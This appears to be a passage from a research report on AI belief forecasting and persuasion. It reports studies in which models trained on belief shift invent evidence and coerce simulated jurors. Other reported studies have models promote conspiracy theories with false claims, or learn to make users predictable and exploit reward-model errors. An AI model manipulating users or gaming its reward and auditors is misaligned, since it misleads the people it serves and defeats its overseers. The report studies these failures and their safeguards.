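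The table uses the earlier example of a user who is 50% confident that a herbal supplement cures insomnia. The figures are illustrative, but a standard deviation of 20 points is realistic because GPT-4o's typical error in the PUPPET study was also 20 points.

| Reply | Average final belief | Standard deviation | Lowest expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, leaving users to weigh the evidence | 35 | 20 | 400 |
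| Presses hard for the supplement | 90 | 5 | 25 |
| Presses hard against it | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| Says nothing new | 50 | 5 | 25 |

A model can score equally well by pushing users hard towards a true belief or a false one, so the reward does not favour accuracy in what users believe. An empty reply scores just as well if the model knows the user's starting rating. Agreeing with a user who starts at 95 also works, because the rating has little room to rise and the user has no reason to lower it. Which of these habits a model learned would depend on the rest of its reward. An approval score, for example, would make agreement more likely.

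The incentive can be weak. If the other rewards run from 0 to 1, a developer might divide the squared error by 10,000 to put it on the same scale. The pushy reply would then have an advantage of only 0.0375. Under the earlier formula for how training changes the odds of a behaviour, with a penalty strength of 0.05, a model that pressed hard in 10% of replies would end up doing so in 19%. With five times the weight on accuracy, it would do so in 83%.

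The forecasts would remain honest, because once the model has sent a reply, its best forecast is the average outcome it expects. A developer would see errors fall while the forecasts stayed well calibrated. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the general point that a predictor can shape the data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. Accuracy therefore does not rule out that a forecaster has influenced the people whose beliefs it predicts.

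### Stable and optimal forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In one of the paper's examples, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They distinguish two standards for such a forecast. Let θ stand for the forecasting model's parameters, D(θ) for the outcomes that occur when that model is in use, and ℓ for the loss, such as squared error:

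stable: θ* minimises the average of ℓ(θ) over outcomes from D(θ*)

optimal: θ* minimises the average of ℓ(θ) over outcomes from D(θ)

A stable model is the best fit to the outcomes it has produced. An optimal model has the lowest error when each model is scored on the outcomes it would itself produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In simplified form:

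chance of heads = 0.5 + μ + ε × (forecast − 0.5)

The stable forecast is 0.5 + μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is 0.5 + μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable forecast is 0.75 and the optimal one is about 0.83.

| | Forecast | Real chance of heads | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

The optimal forecast is about 7 points too high, yet it has a lower error than the accurate forecast. Exaggerating moves the coin's odds further from 50–50, which makes the outcome easier to predict. An assistant doesn't need to exaggerate its forecast, because it can shift the user's beliefs with its reply and then forecast the result correctly.

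Ordinary retraining leads to the stable forecast in this example. A forecaster that starts at 70% and is repeatedly refitted to the latest outcomes moves to 74%, then 74.8%, and approaches 75%. *Performative Power* (2022) calls this kind of fitting to past data learning, and distinguishes it from steering. Minimising the error on outcomes that the model itself changes can also steer people towards outcomes it predicts with less error. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) connects steering with the power of digital platforms, since a forecaster can steer people only as far as they respond to it.

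Stability doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that look for stable points settle on the model with the highest error after its own effects are taken into account.

### Predictable users and hidden incentives

*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) quotes a related argument about social media from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Russell argued that an algorithm built to maximise clicks will change users' preferences "so that they become more predictable", rather than simply find what users like. He argued that people with extreme political views are more predictable in what they click. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy would benefit from predictable users directly, rather than through the clicks they produce.

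Russell's claim is hard to test on real feeds because extreme posts may also get more immediate clicks, so an algorithm that considered only the next click might show them too. Russell co-wrote the simulated recommender study by Carroll and colleagues, which compared a recommender trained for long-term engagement with a short-sighted one. Both drove users' preferences towards one spot, so planning ahead was not the whole cause of the problem in that simulation. It did make the problem worse, as the long-term recommender shifted preferences more and scored 35% worse on the researchers' measure, which penalised unwanted shifts.

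Whether a system exploits such an incentive also depends on how it learns. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines an incentive as present if some behaviour would improve performance, and as hidden if the training method would not discover this. In the paper's simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error now, but removes all variation in the other at the next step, making it perfectly predictable.

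The programs almost never learned this trick under ordinary training. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many copies of the program at once and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. The programs then often learned the trick, especially when there were many copies and frequent replacements, although the measure of success had not changed. In a second test, a program could give up some reward now to gain more later. One standard algorithm kept doing this in three of five runs, even though it was set to ignore future rewards.

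Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that predicted clicks. With the outer loop, its accuracy rose faster, and users' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, so a weak forecaster may show no sign of a problem that a better one would have. Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations changed users' interests, it provides little evidence of how strong the effect is on real platforms.

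A developer can create an outer loop unintentionally. If the developer compares several versions of an assistant and keeps the one that best predicts its own users' beliefs, this favors versions whose users are predictable, even if training never rewarded accuracy.

### When the incentive operates

The accuracy score creates this incentive only if it can affect what the assistant says.

| Set-up | Does the score favour making users predictable? |
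|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning rewards the reply and the forecast together | Yes |
| The assistant learns to forecast from fixed transcripts | Not directly, though its replies may change as a side effect |
| The score trains only a separate forecaster | No |
| A separate forecaster picks the drafts whose effects it is surest about | Yes |
| The developer keeps the version with the lowest error on its own users | Yes, but more slowly |

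The models that El and Zou trained to predict their audience's thoughts belong to the second group, because they made predictions about texts that already existed.

No published experiment appears to have trained a conversational assistant on the accuracy of its forecasts of users' beliefs and then checked whether those users became more predictable. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a related test. Researchers would tell a model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask it which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They would then ask again after telling it that they will ignore the answer. If the model tended to predict simple experiments only in the first case, that would suggest it selects predictions that are easy to fulfil.

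A developer could compare how much users' final beliefs vary before and after the assistant is trained. If they vary less and the model's forecasts improve, but it is no better at forecasting the effects of another assistant's conversations, it has probably changed how it talks to users without learning much about them.

The PUPPET study contains a hint that manipulated users are easier to predict. When the adviser had the user's profile and a hidden aim, forecasts correlated better with real belief shifts if the aim was harmful than if it was benign. Shen and colleagues suggest that the harmful strategy was more overt, which made its effects easier to predict.

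The hint is weak, because a correlation can rise when people's real shifts vary more, even if the errors stay the same size. For three of the four forecasters, error size did not differ significantly between conditions. The fourth, Llama, made larger errors when the incentive was harmful, because it overestimated how far people would shift. A reward based on error size would not clearly have favoured the harmful conversations. No one had trained the adviser to make its users predictable, so the study cannot show what such training would do.

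### Separating the forecaster from the speaker

A developer can avoid the incentive by training a separate forecaster and not using its accuracy to reward the assistant or to choose between the assistant's drafts or versions. This may reduce accuracy only slightly, since PUPPET found little sign that GPT-4o had special insight into its own influence. However, the developer has to maintain a second model and retrain it as the assistant changes. If the forecasts also influence the assistant, for example through a penalty, they change the users from whom the next forecaster learns. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

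A cheaper option is to keep one model but not train its replies on the accuracy score. The developer treats the text of each reply as fixed and uses the score to adjust only the probabilities of the words in the forecast. This removes the direct reward for making users predictable. But the same parameters produce both the replies and the forecasts, so training the forecasts can still change the replies. And if the developer chooses between versions of the model by their accuracy scores, that choice can still favor versions whose replies make users more predictable.

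The developer could also score the model only on conversations that the model did not conduct. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a similar approach for an AI system that only answers questions. Occasionally, at random, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the prediction. When people do read the answer, the AI gets no reward. As *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains, this removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions, because nothing that happens after people read an answer affects the reward.

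Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the drawback with predictions of company profits. When people read a prediction, the actual profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would otherwise have made 6 therefore made 7.8 when people read a prediction of 6. The AI's error fell to zero on hidden predictions, but not on those people read.

Hiding answers would not work for belief forecasts, because an answer that nobody reads cannot change anyone's beliefs. The nearest equivalent is to train the forecaster on conversations that people or other assistants conducted, but it would then have no practice with the style of the assistant it must forecast. The developer could still measure its accuracy on that assistant, as long as the result did not affect what the assistant says.

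Krueger and colleagues tried something similar, moving programs between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from the changes it had caused. This mostly worked in their simple tests but not in the news simulation, so a fix that works in a small test may fail when the system and its users are more complicated.

### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a more thorough separation called Scientist AI. The first version, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), would only estimate probabilities and would have no goals that its answers could serve. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to train it. The main requirement is consequence-invariant training, in which the predictor is never rewarded or selected for what happens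 after people use its answers.

The predictor learns from a fixed set of data. It may forecast the effects of its own answers, but those effects cannot adjust it during the same training run, and developers cannot use them to choose between versions. Effects observed later can be added to the data for a future run as ordinary observations. These rules would remove both the direct incentive and the outer loop.

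Bengio and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training loss, before training favours some predictors over others. C is how far training can raise that share. The paper argues that both are small when a harm requires many coordinated errors. Making one user easier to predict requires no such coordination, so the training rules matter more than the theorem for belief forecasts.

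The proposal has drawbacks. Developers would have to convert the training data into statements that distinguish established facts from things people have merely said. The paper specifies what that conversion must achieve but does not give a finished method. Developers would also have to train the predictor from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model. The predictor would not talk to users, so another model would have to write the replies. The safety argument does not cover that model or deliberate misuse, such as using an honest predictor to find the most persuasive lie.

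If users see the forecasts, there may be several answers that would each come true because it was given. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks how likely a start-up is to succeed. If investors react to the answer, either 10% or 90% might prove correct. Bengio and colleagues would have a separate program choose between such answers by explicit rules that people can audit. Heitzig objects that any freedom to choose gives a capable system a way to steer events, perhaps towards a world that is easier to predict.

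Heitzig proposes that the system instead report a range set by a mathematical rule. In simple cases, the range runs from what would happen if the system gave no answer to the self-fulfilling value that people would reach by asking again after each answer. The range would be 6 to 10.5 for the company in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, assuming that investors respond to ranges in a similar way. The system then can't choose what to report, but a wide range may be of little use to someone making a decision. Keeping belief forecasts private prevents users from reacting to them, but the assistant's replies can still make users more predictable.

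## Safeguards tested against these failures

Separating the forecaster from the speaker removes the incentive to make users predictable, but an assistant rewarded for changing beliefs would still gain from lies that work. One remedy is to give it rules about how it may persuade people, and Wei and colleagues tried several kinds on their courtroom prosecutors.

### Rules about how to persuade

The first safeguard tested was an instruction listing the 31 tactics the prosecutor could use and the 11 it must never use, with a definition of each. Before any training on belief shift, the list reduced the number of forbidden tactics used per game by 6.2% in the 4-billion-parameter model and 13.8% in the 8-billion-parameter one.

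Before reinforcement learning began, some prosecutors also learned to imitate 614 example games in which the auditor model had found no forbidden tactics. Examples from the prosecutor's own base model cut forbidden tactics by 19.2% in the smaller model and 27.2% in the larger. Examples from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, cut them by 45.1% in the smaller model and 16.4% in the larger.

The improvement faded during 100 steps of training on belief shift. Prosecutors that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed more honest than those that had not, but they too drifted back to forbidden tactics. In some games, the model's written reasoning correctly identified which tactics were forbidden, but its speech used them anyway. Neither the list nor the examples had changed the reward, so training still favoured whatever shifted the juror's belief.

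Wei and colleagues had more success when they changed the reward itself:

reward = (final belief − initial belief) + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of forbidden tactics used

With a perfect auditor, a tactic would increase the reward only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 0.3, and the stubborn juror's belief could rise by at most 0.9. If the auditor caught a tactic only half the time, the average penalty would drop to 0.15. The auditor also counts each tactic at most once per game, so inventing six witnesses brings no larger penalty than inventing one.

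The table gives the results after 200 steps of training with this penalty. All the prosecutors had the list of tactics.

| Starting model | Size | Forbidden tactics per game | Shift in the juror's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clean examples | 4 billion | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| | 8 billion | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Examples from GPT-5.4-mini | 4 billion | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| | 8 billion | −60.5% | +48.5% |

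The penalised prosecutors still became more persuasive, but by much less than those trained on belief shift alone, which had improved by about 76% and 132% (without the list). With GPT-5.4-mini's examples, the small models balanced honesty and persuasion about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, such as telling the juror what probability of guilt to hold. Inventing and distorting evidence were harder to remove, and these are the tactics most likely to leave someone with a false belief.

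The same Qwen model served as the juror and as the auditor that counted the tactics, both to set the penalty and to measure success. If a prosecutor learned to phrase a made-up claim so that this auditor missed it, both the reward and the published results would improve. Humans checked the auditor's verdicts on penalised models only at step 100, not on the final versions. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different juror, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. That makes the result less likely to depend on one juror, but it does not show whether another auditor would find more dishonesty.

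A third approach was to teach the prosecutor to recognise inventions, using invented claims, real evidence, real evidence with one detail changed, and paraphrases of real evidence. Its accuracy became nearly perfect, yet it used almost as many forbidden tactics as before. Learning to recognise inventions does not discourage a model from using them if they still earn reward. The penalised models used far fewer forbidden tactics but did not become much better at spotting inventions.

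### Instructions to use only accurate claims

Simply telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments worked much better in experiments by Costello and colleagues, which involved 3,996 people and no training on belief shift. The instruction made the model about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but left it about as effective at arguing against them.

Part of the change came from GPT-4o arguing against theories it was supposed to promote. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, often because it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as it was without the instruction.

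OpenAI's ordinary safeguards did little by themselves. The standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theories in 97% of conversations, the same rate as a version with its safeguards removed. In a later experiment, the researchers tested four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. The table covers the conversations in which the models were told to promote a theory.

| Model | Promoted the theory | Clearly false claims | Change in belief (points) |
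|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, so a developer can build in a restraint that withstands a request to lie. It is unclear whether that restraint would withstand reinforcement learning on belief shift. Wei and colleagues instructed their prosecutors to be honest, but training weakened the effect of those instructions.

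Among the three models that complied, the one that made the fewest false claims raised belief the most. Belief in the theories rose by about 5 points even in the most accurate quarter of GPT-4o's conversations under the accuracy instruction, so checking claims one at a time would not have caught all the misleading arguments.

If every claim in a reply is true but a belief forecaster predicts that the user will move away from what the evidence supports, the reply may be leaving out something important. A developer could penalise such replies or send them to a reviewer. Costello and colleagues did not test this combination, which would need a reference belief and a forecaster that works before the user responds.

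### Giving no credit for changing the user

The safeguards so far try to identify bad influence. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose removing the benefit of influence altogether. They call a part of the world "delicate" if a good outcome for it is hard to define and deliberate action could easily harm it. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs.

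Their method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have after some default action:

ordinary score = U(a, Zₐ)

path-specific score = U(a, Z_default)

Here a is the action, U is the reward, Zₐ is the state of the delicate part after that action, and Z_default is its state after the default action. The agent still earns reward for the action's other effects, but not for any gain that comes from changing the delicate part.

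In the paper's simplest example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific score is calculated as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it responds to changes in the delicate part but has no reason to cause them.

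For an assistant that sells the herbal supplement, the delicate part could be the user's confidence that it works. Suppose the chance of a sale equals that confidence, which starts at 50%. The flattering reply raises it to 70% and the accurate one lowers it to 30%, so their ordinary scores are 0.7 and 0.3. If the default leaves confidence unchanged, both replies get a path-specific score of 0.5. A reply that makes ordering easier, and so adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a sale at any level of confidence, scores 0.6. The assistant can therefore raise its path-specific score by making ordering easier, but not by flattering the user.

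The assistant is also not rewarded for correcting the user, since an accurate reply scores no higher than a flattering one. A developer who wants the assistant to inform people would have to reward accuracy separately. If the reward is belief shift itself, every reply earns the same path-specific score, so the score can't guide training. The method therefore suits assistants trained on sales or approval, where changing beliefs is only a means to the reward.

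This approach, unlike a penalty on predicted harm to beliefs, does not address accidental influence. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on the simulated news recommender from Krueger and colleagues, treating users' interests as delicate. Interests drifted more slowly than with ordinary training, accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Interests still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift. Similarly, an assistant that learned a flattering style from its original training data could keep misleading people without any incentive to do so.

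The method also requires a lot of information. The developer has to map which parts of the world affect which others, estimate users' beliefs, and predict what those beliefs would have been after the default action. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot measure the relevant effects, so the developer needs a simulation or further assumptions. A belief forecaster could supply some of the predictions. The crudest version holds the belief at its starting value, so it needs only the starting rating.

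### Limits on optimisation

Penalties and forecasts become less reliable as training finds cases that the auditor or forecaster misjudges. A developer can respond by optimising less. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a model can be optimised against a reward model before the reward model becomes unreliable. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against the small ones and checked the result with the large one.

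The large model's score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, the curves were roughly:

best-of-n selection: score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: score = d × (α − β × log d)

The value of α reflects the early gain, and β reflects how quickly errors reduce it. For best-of-n selection, the score peaks at d = α / (2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the score would peak at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 drafts, and the gain would be gone at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

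A penalty on divergence from the starting model, the usual precaution in reinforcement learning, only had the same effect as stopping training sooner. It did not improve the true score at any given distance from that model. Training reward models on more data helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the data. In their model, the average gain in true quality can be no larger than:

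σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread in quality among possible replies, K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise this limit and risks exploiting errors. The logarithm grows slowly, so with p set to 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 38%. Square-root-of-log growth closely fitted the results of the experiments, although a 70-billion-parameter reward model again took the place of people. Data on belief change is scarce, so a developer following this rule would have to stop optimising early.

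Knowing exactly when to stop training is harder. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall in true reward. They worked with small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks, where the fall occurred in 19.3% of runs. For language models, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that stopping when a detector found signs of reward hacking gave better results, as judged by GPT-4, than the usual divergence penalty.

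A softer version of best-of-n selection favours high-scoring drafts but doesn't always send the top one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, with the right degree of softening, this version could match the best result of ordinary selection and largely maintain it as the number of drafts grew. But in some cases the reward model was so poor that selection lowered true quality from the start.

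Combining several reward models is another option, since an error in one may not appear in the others. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), performance with ensembles stayed close to its best even after 10,000 training steps. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), which used human judgements as training data, found that ensembles of five were more robust than single models, especially when the members were pretrained separately, but that all five sometimes shared the same mistake. For example, summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for overall quality wrote ones that were too long.

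The problem persists with newer models. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a group of evaluators whose combined reward kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell. An ensemble of belief forecasters could easily have this weakness, because the language models' judgments about persuasion in Chen and colleagues' test matched one another much more closely than they matched people's.

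All these limits help when a developer's score is an imperfect measure of what they want. They help much less when the score accurately measures the wrong thing. In the courtroom, the juror's belief kept rising as the lies increased, so a rule to stop when persuasion declined would not have triggered. The developer would have needed a rule to stop when honesty declined. Stopping when persuasion peaks would also help a developer who wants the most persuasive assistant possible.

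### Asking people what they believe

A check is most useful if it does not share the scorer's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that Bai and colleagues' experiment with two reward models may have understated reward hacking because both models had the same pretraining. For belief forecasts, the best available check is to ask people about their beliefs and, as with any other monitor, to keep their answers out of the reward.

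*EvalStop* (2026) simulates a rule of this general kind. Training stops after several outside evaluations in a row show a decline, and the developer keeps the best earlier version. In the simulation, the rule was a better guide to when to stop than the reward model's score, and it stopped only 1.5% of healthy training runs early. But the training curves were artificial, and the study didn't measure beliefs.

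The number of people needed to do this depends on how small a change the developer wants to catch. In the PUPPET study, belief shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, detecting a 5-point difference in the average shift between two versions would take about 300 people per version. Checking ten versions against the original would take about 3,300 people, fewer than took part in Costello and colleagues' experiments. The chance of at least one false alarm in ten such checks could reach about 40%, which is a reason to wait for several bad results in a row.

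The questions have to be about beliefs, not satisfaction. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, people who heard the case for a conspiracy theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative than people who heard the case against one. Their trust in AI also rose more.

Testing a version that might mislead people exposes participants to some harm, but a correction can undo much of it. After the standard GPT-4o had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them and had it rebut its false claims in a second conversation. Belief in the theory fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its level before the first conversation. The researchers made the correction immediately and knew what to correct. A developer whose assistant has been misleading users for months may have neither advantage.

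### Labels and lessons for users

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether telling users that an assistant is trying to influence them protects them. The 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers, picked a book to receive using either a search page or a chatbot run by one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly labelled a fifth of the books "sponsored".

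Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion. The table shows the average score.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
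| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels lowered the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The published standard errors suggest that the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase. Even a 12-point reduction would leave that share far higher than it was on the search page.

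Participants could then swap their book for $1. After the researchers explained the experiment and identified the sponsored books, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot, including the group that had seen the labels. Most people who had kept their book before the explanation still kept it.

The labels identified products, so the result does not show how people would react to a notice that an assistant had been rewarded in training for changing minds. A false belief may also be harder to give up than a choice of novel. But *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites other studies in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reliably reduce their influence.

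Fan and colleagues tried teaching people instead. In their tutorial, people play a language model in training, for example by choosing the reply that a reward model would prefer. About half of the 274 participants watched a video on the history of AI rather than taking the tutorial. Everyone then talked with a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money for no stated reason, or recommended a hotel.

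The tutorial cut the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of the people without it were persuaded, about 37% of those with it would be. The result only just reached statistical significance, and the confidence interval runs from a 4% reduction in the odds to a 65% reduction. The persuasion attempt came right after the tutorial, so the study does not show how long the effect lasts.

### Evidence for each safeguard

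In the table, "models only" includes simulated users and recommenders, and "people" means that researchers measured the safeguard's effect on human participants.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden tactics and clean examples | Dishonest persuasion | Models only | Fades when training rewards belief shift |
| Penalty for forbidden tactics | Dishonest persuasion | Models only | Tactics that the auditor misses |
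| Instruction to use only accurate claims | False claims | People | Misleading use of true claims |
| Penalty for predicted harm to beliefs | False beliefs | Models only | Choice of reference belief |
| Path-specific objective | Earning reward by changing the user | Models only | Accidental influence |
| Early stopping and softened selection | Exploiting errors in the score | Models only | Scores that measure the wrong thing |
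| Ensemble of reward models | Exploiting errors in the score | Models only | Errors that all the members share |
| Separate forecaster and speaker | Making users predictable | Untested in assistants | Forecasts that still influence replies |
| Belief monitor kept out of training | Learning to evade the monitor | Untested | Gradual selection for good readings |
| Stopping rule based on people's beliefs | Errors in the forecaster | Untested | Cost, and harm to small groups |
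| Correction after the conversation | False beliefs that persist | People | Someone must know which claims were false |
| Warning and "Sponsored" labels | Hidden aims | People | Most people still chose sponsored books |
| Tutorial on how models learn | Users' unfamiliarity with AI persuasion | People | One small study with no later follow-up |

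## Who should be able to build and use a belief forecaster

Most of these safeguards work only if the developer wants them to. A forecaster that helps a careful developer would also help someone who wants users to believe whatever is profitable. That person could turn the penalty into a reward just by changing its sign. Researchers who collect data on belief change, and companies that could train forecasters on it, therefore have to decide whether the protective uses justify the risk and whom to trust with the forecasters.

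### Why build one at all

People can sometimes limit an AI's influence without measuring it. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update without measuring anyone's beliefs, and Wei and colleagues more than halved their prosecutors' use of forbidden tactics by penalising the tactics themselves. The argument for building forecasters starts from the premise that nobody can limit influence without measuring it, which is too strong if taken literally.

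But rules about wording do not control effects, which is why Shen and colleagues call for audits of "belief impact". Such an audit doesn't need a forecaster, because a developer can measure belief change more accurately by asking people what they believe before and after a conversation. However, a developer can run a forecaster every day, including on conversations with users who would never answer a survey. The premise therefore supports measurement in general, but it supports using forecasters only where asking people would be too slow or expensive.

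A further premise is that withholding forecasters would achieve little, because people who want to persuade their users can already run tests on them. Chai did this with its chatbot, and any online shop can do it by counting sales. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their forecaster through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which was open to ordinary customers.

The data would also be affordable for a large organisation. Conversations in that study lasted nine minutes on average, so 56,283 of them would take about 8,400 hours. If participants earned £10 an hour, this would cost roughly £84,000, plus surveys, software and staff. A large political campaign could easily afford that, but a small extremist group might not.

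### What a release would add

That difference in budgets is the best argument against publishing forecasters or the data behind them. A release would save a political party very little money, but it could give a small group a forecaster it would never have built itself. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could use the technique to promote radical ideologies or stir up unrest in a rival country. They also warn that powerful organisations with privileged access to such training could use it to shape public opinion and become more powerful still. Keeping forecasters and their data secret reduces the first danger but increases the second.

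How much a dataset helps a persuader depends on its size. PUPPET has 1,035 conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues' forecaster used about 54 times as many. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Conversations and comparisons are different units, but PUPPET alone is probably too small to train a good reward model. It is large enough to test one, as Shen and colleagues did with four language models. Small datasets are safer to publish than large ones because they are more useful for checking forecasters than for building them.

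Opponents of release also assume that commercial pressure would favour persuasion. The history of engagement ranking supports this, but a seller who can count purchases can train on those directly and has little need for data on beliefs. Belief data is more useful when the outcome is hard to observe, as when a campaign cannot see how each person votes or a developer checking for harm cannot see that a user is happy with a false belief. Releasing it would therefore help political persuaders and auditors more than shops.

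AISI, the UK government body that took part in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, reports in its post *How do AI models persuade?* that there is little evidence so far of anyone using conversational AI for malicious persuasion at scale, but warns that this may change. Covert persuasion is hard to detect, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

### Whether misuse is easier than protection

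For a single reply, a belief forecaster is easier to misuse than to use as a safeguard. A persuader only needs to rank drafts, and even a poor ranking helps on average. A developer who wants to block harmful replies also needs accurate forecasts of how much each reply will change the user's belief, a reference belief to compare against, and few false alarms. Current forecasters cannot meet these requirements for individual users.

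Defenders can answer that they don't have to assess replies one at a time. A developer comparing two versions of an assistant also needs only to rank them by how far they move people from the evidence. False alarms about individual conversations then matter much less because nobody has to investigate them.

An auditor can also use averages to detect effects as small as those a persuader gains. Suppose again that forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that they fully reflect differences between versions. The auditor would need about 1,200 conversations per version for an 80% chance of detecting the 2.32 points that selection added for the Llama models, and about 16,000 for the 0.63 points it added for frontier models. If the forecasts reflected only half of each difference, the auditor would need four times as many conversations, which a large company has in a day.

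The reference belief is harder to do without, but an auditor can choose which claims to test the assistant on. They could use a few hundred medical and financial claims with good evidence, and leave out questions such as how much to tax wealth. The audit would then miss influence on contested political questions, where a persuader might most want to use a forecaster.

Defenders have another disadvantage that better statistics would not remove. They can audit an assistant only if they can obtain its conversations, which requires the operator's cooperation or some way around it. A persuader can download an open model and run it privately without anyone's permission.

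However, a persuader has to find an audience. ChatGPT alone has more than 700 million weekly users, according to a figure that Shen and colleagues quote. Careful monitoring at one company of that size could protect far more people than most persuaders could reach. Although misuse is technically easier, whether misuse or monitoring would affect more people depends mainly on what the largest companies do with their forecasters.

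### What researchers have released

Researchers have made different choices about what to publish. Shen and colleagues put the PUPPET dataset on GitHub, a public site for sharing code and data. They say their purpose is protective, and they left out extreme subjects such as self-harm. In their ethics statement, they discuss deceiving participants and securing their data, but not the possibility that someone might use the conversations to train a model to persuade people.

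Hackenburg and colleagues published their code and replication materials, but not the raw conversation logs, for privacy reasons. The forecaster can't be downloaded either, because OpenAI hosts the models that customers fine-tune through its service. Outsiders can therefore study the method and check the statistics, but would have to collect their own conversations to rebuild the forecaster.

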